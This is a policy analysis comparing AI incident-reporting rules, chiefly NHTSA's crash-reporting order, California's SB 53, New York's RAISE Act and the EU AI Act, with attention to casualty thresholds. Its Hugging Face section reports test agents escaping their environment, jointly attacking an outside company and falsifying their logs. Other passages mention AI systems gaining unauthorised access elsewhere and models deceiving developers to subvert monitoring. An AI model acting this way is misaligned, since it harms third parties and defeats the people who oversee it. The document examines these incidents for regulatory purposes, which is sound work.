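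A regulator that finds a file listing 40 of 200 injuries can't tell from the number whether the developer deliberately split the total, made an honest judgement about where one incident ended, or never learned of the other 160. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

Deliberate splitting leaves evidence in the timing of decisions and in internal messages. A regulator should check whether the developer changed how it grouped injuries as the total approached 50, and whether it used the same grouping when fixing the fault. If its engineers treated the 200 injuries as one problem and its lawyers filed them as five, the split was probably deliberate. Penalties make sense for deliberate splitting, and a ban on any split that has the effect of avoiding the threshold would spare the regulator from proving motive.

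Penalties do little good when two competent people could apply the rule and reach different totals. A developer that doesn't yet know whether insulin and painkiller errors share a cause needs a clear default for whether to count them together, and someone to ask. The Consumer Product Safety Commission invites manufacturers to consult its staff when they are unsure whether an injury is serious enough to count under section 37. An AI regulator could similarly advise developers on which incidents to group, and publish its answers so that other developers count the same way.

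A company's failure to look for injuries is harder to detect, since it may have no record of the ones it missed. The Commission observes that "prudent manufacturers" will keep an index of their lawsuits, but section 37 does not require one. OSHA's 1994 rule addressed part of the problem. Under it, the reporting deadline ran from when any employee or agent, including a receptionist or switchboard operator, learned of a reportable incident. Employers had wanted it to run from when the person responsible for reporting found out. Under an equivalent rule for AI developers, the deadline would run from when a customer-support worker read a complaint describing a reportable incident.

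Such a rule does not help if nobody complains, so outside records are useful for finding unreported cases. OSHA could estimate that employers were failing to report half or more of severe injuries because workers' compensation programmes receive claims for many of the same injuries. Hospitals, poison centres and courts might each hold records of some of the 200 people in the example, but those records would reveal the connection only if someone had noted that an AI model recommended the dose.

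## Automated vehicles: the US crash-reporting order

Since 2021, companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Few other mandatory reporting schemes for AI have several years of data. Each crash requires its own report, so a company gains nothing by splitting a harm total across several incidents. The company also does not have to decide whether its software was to blame. But the reports do not include how many miles the companies' vehicles drove, so the crash totals are easy to misread.

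### Who must report, and when

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies only to companies NHTSA has named, currently 106 carmakers, suppliers, software developers and fleet operators. An older scheme required some manufacturers to report deaths every quarter, but only if someone outside the company claimed there was a defect. Those reports did not identify which vehicles had automation.

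The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, or "Level 2" on the industry's scale, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) can do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Vehicles with these systems include driverless taxis, test cars with a safety driver, and cars whose driver must be ready to take over.

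| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an inflated airbag, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report in 5 days | Report in 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report in 5 days |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report the next month |
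| Damage of $1,000 or less, if another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

These results count no matter which vehicle or person they affect. Suppose a driverless taxi brakes suddenly and the car behind swerves into a cyclist. If anyone alleges that the braking contributed to the crash, the taxi's operator must report it, even though the taxi touched nobody.

Unlike aviation's damage thresholds, the $1,000 threshold matters only when another vehicle hits the automated one. If a driverless taxi scrapes a parked car, the company must report the crash even if the repairs cost $200, because the taxi did the hitting. NHTSA wanted to filter out minor crashes in which someone drives into a stationary automated vehicle. The company estimates the damage itself and doesn't need to wait for a repair bill.

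A crash is reportable only if the system was also engaged at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts too. The 30-second window, in which a car at 65 miles an hour travels more than half a mile, covers many crashes in which the driver took over just before the impact. The test is whether the system was engaged, which companies can often check in the vehicle's records, rather than whether it caused the crash. The disadvantage is that companies must report some crashes that had nothing to do with automation, such as a drunk driver badly damaging a robotaxi at a red light.

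The deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of a crash, meaning information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report an allegation without waiting to verify it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wants reports while the evidence is still fresh. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

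### The narrowing of 2025

In 2025, NHTSA kept the order's structure but reduced companies' reporting duties. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. Before the change, companies had one day to report a death, a trip to hospital or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to report every crash involving automated driving, however minor, and file a monthly report even if they had no crashes. The order also covered driver-assistance crashes in which the most serious outcome was that a vehicle was towed away.

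NHTSA's case for the longer deadline is strong. According to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet the one-day limit, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after especially noteworthy crashes. The agency also had good reason to stop requiring several companies to report the same crash, since the duplicates rarely helped investigators and sometimes confused them.

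The financial savings are modest. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. At the agency's estimate of about $126 an hour, the difference is worth roughly $1.5 million a year, or about $14,000 per company. Some of the reduction in hours comes from better estimates and more experienced staff, not from the new rules.

The main objection concerns driver assistance. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the removal of tow-away crashes and argued that NHTSA should strengthen the programme instead of cutting requirements. A car can hit a barrier hard enough to need towing without setting off an airbag or sending anyone to hospital. If a steering fault caused a series of such crashes, the carmaker would no longer have to report any of them under the order. It would still have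 to report a safety defect under a separate law, but only once it had recognised one.

The $1,000 threshold creates a similar gap. If a driverless car often brakes for no reason, other cars will probably rear-end it in a series of minor crashes. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to crashes even when the automated vehicle is stationary. It relies on more serious crashes, complaints and news reports to reveal the problem, and says that reports of minor collisions are less likely to be useful. Most of these reports probably are less useful individually, but workplace regulators found that a pattern of small incidents can reveal a hazard that no single incident does.

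Companies with no crashes no longer have to file monthly reports, so when a company files nothing, NHTSA cannot tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report one.

In 2026, NHTSA reviewed the order again and received fourteen comments, most of which supported keeping it. One commenter wanted to exempt driver-assistance systems, but the agency replied that reports on them had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. In May, it decided to keep the order unchanged for now and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation.

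Automated vehicles can cause harm without crashing. In July, Popa reported in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) that driverless vehicles were entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, the order would not require a report unless there had been a physical impact. NHTSA learned of the problem anyway and gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions. The administration was also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

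### What the reports contain

NHTSA expects to receive the following numbers of reports each year.

| Type of report | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance, within five days | 3,704 |
| Automated driving, within five days | 2,810 |
| Automated driving, the next month | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier reports | 445 |
| Total | 9,574 |

These numbers are estimates, although NHTSA says the driver-assistance figure is consistent with the reports it has received under the 2025 rules. Almost half of the expected crashes involving automated driving are minor enough for a monthly report.

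A regulator can handle this volume. NHTSA staff take about 15 minutes to review most reports. At that rate, reviewing them all would take about 2,400 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job, though some reports take much longer. The reports also lead to investigations. NHTSA cited individual crash reports by number when it investigated whether Tesla's automation was committing traffic violations, mostly at intersections.

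NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies. According to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, one crash can still produce several reports if companies have different information about it. NHTSA gives matching reports a shared identifier, but the matching can fail if a company enters the wrong vehicle number. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies also mixed up driver assistance and automated driving, so some crashes may be in the wrong category.

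Differences in how companies learn about crashes are a bigger problem. A robotaxi usually sends its operator detailed data straight away. Many privately owned cars with driver assistance record or transmit much less, so the carmaker may hear about a crash weeks later from the owner, or never. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other of 20, the one with better data will look more than four times as dangerous. A chatbot developer is closer to the second carmaker, since it often has to rely on a user or relative to report the harm.

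Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Outside researchers can't tell whether a software update fixed or introduced a fault if they don't know the version, and there may be no public account of what the system did if the description is withheld.

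### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

NHTSA opened an inquiry in August 2025 after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and others over time. It blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

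The following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed about 120 reports that might have been late. For each one, the agency asked when Tesla first had notice of the crash, because the deadline runs from that date. Tesla had given "Internal Data Process Review" as the source of some reports, which suggests it found those crashes in data it already held.

Whether those reports were late could therefore depend on the meaning of "notice". A report might be months overdue if Tesla had notice when a car transmitted the data, but on time if it had notice only when an employee found the crash in the data. The order's definition favours the earlier date, because it includes information received from vehicles in any form. A deadline that ran from "discovery", as SB 53's does, would leave more room for dispute.

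NHTSA also had information alleging that Tesla had failed to report crashes described in customers' claims. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA asked how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that its vehicle data did not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. According to a news article cited in the letter, Tesla had blamed that crash on a drunk driver. Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to reply. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

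Late reports are fairly easy to find because each one shows when the crash happened and when the company filed the report. Missing reports are harder to detect. NHTSA looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, but those sources may not show whether driver assistance was engaged.

### Why a crash count needs mileage

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. A fleet with a crash rate this low can still produce many reports.

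Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on the same roads. Driverless cars with a rate 82% lower would have 0.72 per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have about 194 injury crashes, compared with 1,080 for human drivers. Someone who saw only the 194 reports could easily conclude that the driverless cars were dangerous.

The 82% figure comes from the company itself, and it depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. People don't report every minor injury to the police, so a comparison that ignored this would make human drivers look safer than they are. Using human crashes from more dangerous roads would make them look less safe. The analysis also can't show much about deaths, because even human drivers would have had only about three over that distance, at the US rate of a little over one per 100 million miles.

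As with any raw count of incidents, the number of reports depends on use, danger and detection:

reports = miles driven × crashes per mile × share of crashes the company learns about

The following example uses three invented fleets and the same assumed human rate of four injury crashes per million miles.

| Fleet | Miles in a year | Injury crashes per million miles | Share the company learns about | Reports |
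|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large robotaxi fleet | 100 million | 0.72 | 100% | 72 |
| Private cars with driver assistance | 100 million | 4 | 10% | 40 |
| Small robotaxi fleet | 1 million | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The safest fleet files the most reports, and the most dangerous files the fewest. If the law required a company to report only after 50 known injury crashes in a year, it would apply only to the safest fleet. If the large fleet doubled its mileage and cut its crash rate by a quarter, its reports would rise from 72 to 108 even though its cars had become safer.

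A regulator that knew the mileage could identify the dangerous fleet from just ten crashes, which might otherwise look like a good record for a year. At the human rate, a fleet driving a million miles should have about four injury crashes, and would have ten or more by chance less than 1% of the time.

In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but it refused. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. Waiting until then makes sense for a crash that is alarming by itself. But the small fleet's ten crashes might each look ordinary, and NHTSA would then have no obvious reason to open an investigation and ask for the mileage.

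Robotaxi operators could easily supply the missing mileage figures, since they track their own vehicles. For driver assistance, the relevant figure is miles driven with the system engaged, which carmakers may not know if their cars send back little data. NHTSA could start by requiring only robotaxi operators to report monthly mileage.

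## California and New York: more than fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most capable AI models since January 2026. NHTSA requires a report when a driverless taxi scrapes a parked car, but SB 53 sets a far higher threshold for some kinds of harm. A model could help someone kill 50 people without its developer having to tell the state. The figure of 50 appears in the definition of only one of the four types of incident that developers must report, though it indirectly affects another. New York has adopted the same definitions in a law that takes effect in January 2027.

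### The four reportable incidents

California's SB 53, as enacted, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One concerns a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves.

| Incident | What must happen before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission | One death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
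| Loss of control of a model | One death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No injury, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Catastrophic harm counts only if it results from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. A model that misread the units in prescriptions could kill a thousand patients without meeting this definition. The statute also requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable", so a developer might argue that the law doesn't cover a disaster nobody could have predicted.

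The casualty total combines deaths and serious injuries, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Property damage is a separate test. It includes damage to intangible property, which probably covers data, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count.

The threshold drops from 51 casualties to one if the incident involves a loss of control. If a model gives a man expert help with a chemical weapon and he kills 40 people, the developer doesn't have to report it. The model did what its user asked, so nobody lost control of it, and 40 deaths are too few to count as catastrophic. But if an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks one person's arm, the developer must report it.

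It makes sense to treat loss of control more strictly, because a small accident of this kind may be an early sign of larger ones. But the statute doesn't define "loss of control". If a developer decides that an agent merely followed a badly worded instruction, one injury is no longer enough to require a report. The statute doesn't define "bodily injury" or "serious injury" either, whereas US aviation rules define serious injury using criteria such as hours in hospital and the percentage of skin burned.

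Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but the developer still has to judge whether the deception shows an increase in catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Honest engineers could easily disagree about that, and they would have no count of victims to settle the question. The category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

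### Deadlines, penalties and confidentiality

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Developers may amend the report later.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This duty provides limited early warning because it applies only to critical safety incidents and, except in cases of deception, an event qualifies as one only after someone has been harmed.

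Under SB 53, a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of its revenue for the year. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty for them. By comparison, a carmaker that withholds a related series of crash reports from NHTSA can face a penalty of about $139 million.

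The legislature kept the reports out of public records because information in them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only those reports that come from developers.

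SB 53 also protects employees who report to the attorney general if their job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer worried about an accident that might kill 30 people could therefore have trouble relying on the second ground, although other California laws protect employees who report violations.

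### From "mass casualties" to 50

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047 (2024), which contained no casualty figure. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, that bill focused on preventing "critical harms". It defined them as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. Developers would have had to report some incidents before any such harm occurred, such as a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

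Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The next bills in California and New York replaced "mass casualties" with a number.

| Text | Casualties | Damage | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | 72 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | 72 hours |
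| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | 15 days |
| SB 53, as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | 72 hours |

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explained that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". This is a reason to choose a high number, but it doesn't explain why the number should be 100.

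It is unclear why 50 was later chosen. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The list includes a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and a decision to limit some categories to incidents that actually caused harm, but not the lower casualty figure, which by itself would make more incidents reportable.

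Those changes of wording probably mattered more than the change from 100 to 50.

| Incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after a death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable after a death, a bodily injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only after a death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
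| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 casualties from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | More than 50 casualties from a single incident |

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* criticised the change to the rule on hacking. Copying a model's weights doesn't itself injure anyone. The injury might come months later, when someone uses the stolen model, and the developer may never hear of it or connect it to the theft. The July draft would have required a report while the authorities might still have had time to find the thief.

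The change to the aggregation rule also partly offsets the lower threshold. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent extorts 12 hospitals in turn by disabling their equipment, and ten patients at each suffer serious injuries. Under the July wording, this could count as one scheme with 120 casualties, above the threshold of 100. Under the final wording, the developer could treat each hospital as a separate incident with ten casualties, below the new threshold of 50. It would then have to report only if another category applied, such as loss of control.

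### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, covered incidents that had not yet hurt anyone if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws now define catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents identically. New York thus gave up its broader trigger, though its reporting deadline is still shorter than California's.

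A developer has 72 hours to report an incident to New York's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose a developer learns facts on 1 March that make it reasonable to believe an agent outside its control has injured someone, and confirms this on 20 March. Its New York report is due on 4 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March and has until 4 April.

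The reasonable-belief standard removes some of the incentive to delay an investigation. It also suits large incidents, because a developer with good reason to believe that more than 50 people are hurt doesn't need an exact count. But it doesn't make near misses reportable, because outside the deception category the developer must still reasonably believe that harm has occurred.

New York can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed allowed $10 million and $30 million. Large developers must also file with the department a statement naming their main owners and three contact people, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the programme's costs. The department opened its reporting portal in November 2026.

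New York's department can also write rules to implement the law, and it might use them to explain when several harms count as a single incident. That would help developers apply the 50-casualty threshold. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions of who that state's law covers, and the legislature has to enact them.

Illinois has passed a related law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for more prescriptive rules. Separate state laws may require a developer to report the same incident more than once. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal reporting standard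 instead, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for information about a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

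At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is fairly clear for three of the four categories. The loss-of-control and model-weights categories both require death or injury, and although the agents were out of OpenAI's control, there are no reports that anyone was killed or hurt. The catastrophic-harm category can cover an unsupervised cyberattack, but nothing suggests that the damage came near a billion dollars.

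The deception category is harder to rule out. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving the people who monitor them. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, so the exemption for evaluations meant to elicit deception may not apply. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The agents sought information about a test and hurt nobody, which suggests that it didn't, but hundreds of them had cooperated to attack an outside company without their developer's approval. Snow's published remark doesn't explain how the office weighed these points.

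The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required a report. It didn't require that deception increase catastrophic risk, and it covered loss of control that caused financial damage, which could include Hugging Face's costs of dealing with the attack.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would also have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because the agents' conduct fits that bill's description of a model acting on its own, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether that conduct demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

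Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A narrow trigger makes compliance hard to check, because an absence of reports could mean that developers are breaking the law or that nothing reportable has happened.

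The state and the public had to rely on what OpenAI chose to reveal. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A mandatory report alone would not have fixed this, because SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to investigate. But if the law had covered loss of control without injury, the state might have learned of the problem before the July attack.

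OpenAI did notify European authorities, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable under EU law.

### Proposals for a wider trigger

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

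This definition has no casualty figure, and the word "could" would extend it to some failed attempts. It would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring and left other companies alone, although that might be just as serious a warning. The published request concerns a duty to monitor, so unless the legislature also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect such conduct and still not have to report it.

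*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an executive who thought the costs of stricter rules could hold back OpenAI's competitors. That concern is reasonable for monitoring and security, which OpenAI itself describes as expensive, but less so for reporting, because writing up an incident that a company has already found costs little.

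California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the break-in. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November. Bonta argues that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). An incident can therefore fall below the reporting threshold and still lead to a lawsuit, but only if the state learns of it.

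The lawsuit may also make other companies less willing to disclose incidents voluntarily, which strengthens the case for mandatory reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends extending the requirement to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, similar to the protection European aviation law gives pilots who report their mistakes, to encourage early and candid reports. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases, and developers would have to preserve specified data.

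On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer wrote with Marta Ziosi and others. *Trust but Verify* supports SB 53's basic approach of trusting companies to manage risks while giving the state ways to check their claims. It also concludes that California must ensure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. This call for better information probably does not reflect opposition to SB 53, since several of the report's authors are sympathetic to the law and one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped it.

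Eight days later, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these recommendations, the state would also set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The reporting threshold hasn't changed, since these are only recommendations.

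### The case for and against a high threshold

The main argument for a high threshold is that the state should receive a few reports that clearly deserve its attention. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every security problem at an AI company. Like other companies, AI companies deal with stolen passwords and faulty software, and reports about these would tell the office little about dangerous AI. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, which leaves developers room to experiment.

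A high threshold also reduces the burden on companies and might make them more willing to accept the law. SB 1047 was vetoed, while the narrower SB 53 passed with support from Anthropic. Supporters of a stronger law might reasonably have preferred to accept a weak reporting duty and expand it later rather than risk another veto.

The concern about burden is less convincing now that the law exists. Its scope threshold already excludes most small firms, so a lower harm threshold would add no work for them. The governor's "dozens" of incidents would also be manageable, since NHTSA handles thousands of crash reports a year. Reports on AI agents would take longer to review, but a small team could read several dozen.

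Applying the casualty threshold also requires judgement, even when the injured are easy to count. A developer must decide whether its model materially contributed to the injuries, whether they were serious and whether they came from a single incident. Any of these decisions can keep the total below the threshold.

An incident that kills more than 50 people would also usually become public without a report. Emergency services and journalists would know about the deaths, much as the federal government knew about the Change Healthcare attack months before the official breach report arrived. A report could still reveal that an AI model contributed, which outsiders might not know. But it would arrive too late to prevent that disaster, and there may have been no similar earlier one to learn from.

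The threshold also fits poorly with the law's purpose. The legislature wrote that reporting should keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The break-in was an emerging risk, but SB 53 did not require a report about it, at least on the state's reading. If someone had stolen OpenAI's most capable model the same month, the theft would not have been reportable either until it led to an injury.

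California could fix this without requiring reports of every security problem. It could keep the 50-casualty threshold for harm that people cause by misusing a model, and require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems or someone steals its weights. Neither event is routine, and a developer could recognise both without counting victims. Developers would still not have to report misuse that kills 50 or fewer people. A threshold of one death would cover such misuse, but developers would then have to investigate many more cases in which their model's role was uncertain.

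Lowering the threshold would do less for models that anyone can download and run. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that these models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power self-spreading malware. They also note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026.

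The developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with it, and some of these models fall below the 10^26 scope threshold, so reports would have to come from the people and organisations that an agent harms. California and New York both accept reports from the public, but both apply the same definition of a critical safety incident to every report. If an agent running on a downloaded model wiped a small company's files, the company would generally have no reportable incident.

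## Triggers without a casualty count: EU serious incidents and US control incidents

The EU's AI Act can require a report after a single death. Guidance from three US federal agencies, published in October 2026, defines incidents by what an AI agent did, whether or not anyone was hurt. Neither trigger uses a running total, so a company gains little by splitting one harm into several. Both use words such as "serious" and "significant", which the company interprets first.

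### What counts as serious in the EU

Article 3(49) of the act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

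Under the EU definition, one such harm is enough to make an event a serious incident. In the earlier example of a model that misread prescriptions, 200 people were injured but no monthly file reached the threshold of 50. The first serious injury would have met the EU definition. The EU definition also sets a lower standard of causation than SB 53's "materially contribute". If a doctor relies on a faulty AI reading of a scan and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the harm, even though the doctor chose the treatment.

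The item on fundamental rights has no number and doesn't include the word "serious". Read literally, it covers a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects a single applicant because of her sex. Such a rejection is hard to recognise on its own, because bias usually becomes visible only when someone compares rejection rates across many applicants. A provider that never makes this comparison could have thousands of reportable incidents without knowing it.

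Companies have complained about the other items too. The act defines many of the terms vaguely or not at all, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify them. The draft's criteria for property damage are how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent, according to another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2025). For environmental damage, the draft refers to existing EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. These criteria help, but they are much less precise than aviation's threshold of 48 hours in hospital.

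### Deadlines and a test that counts countries

Article 73 sets reporting deadlines for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or education. Providers report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred, generally within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

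The start of the 15 days is less clear. Taylor Wessing says the deadlines start once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, counts the 15 days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a provider hears of an injury on 2 March, and its engineers conclude on 1 April that the system probably caused it. The report is due on 16 April under the first reading and on 17 March under the second. A provider can send an incomplete first report, so it has little excuse for waiting to finish its investigation.

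A breach of EU law protecting individuals is a widespread infringement if it harms or is likely to harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states, not counting the states where it originated or where the company responsible is based. Breaches with common features also qualify if the same operator commits them in at least three member states at the same time.

The threshold for a widespread infringement is a number of countries. If a German company's hiring tool unlawfully rejects 10,000 women in Germany, the infringement isn't widespread. If it rejects a few dozen in each of France, Spain and Italy, it probably is. American breach laws have the opposite effect, because spreading 10,000 victims over 50 states can leave every state below its threshold. Under the EU's two-day deadline, a pattern across borders can be urgent even when only a small part of it occurs in each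 country.

The cross-border test probably doesn't create a duty to report harms that would otherwise be too small, since Article 73 applies the two-day deadline to reports of serious incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no mechanism for adding together related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses. If an AI tutor mildly worsens the anxiety of 100,000 students without seriously harming any student's health, the EU trigger may never apply.

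### The separate duty for general-purpose models

A separate article, Article 55, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's scope threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

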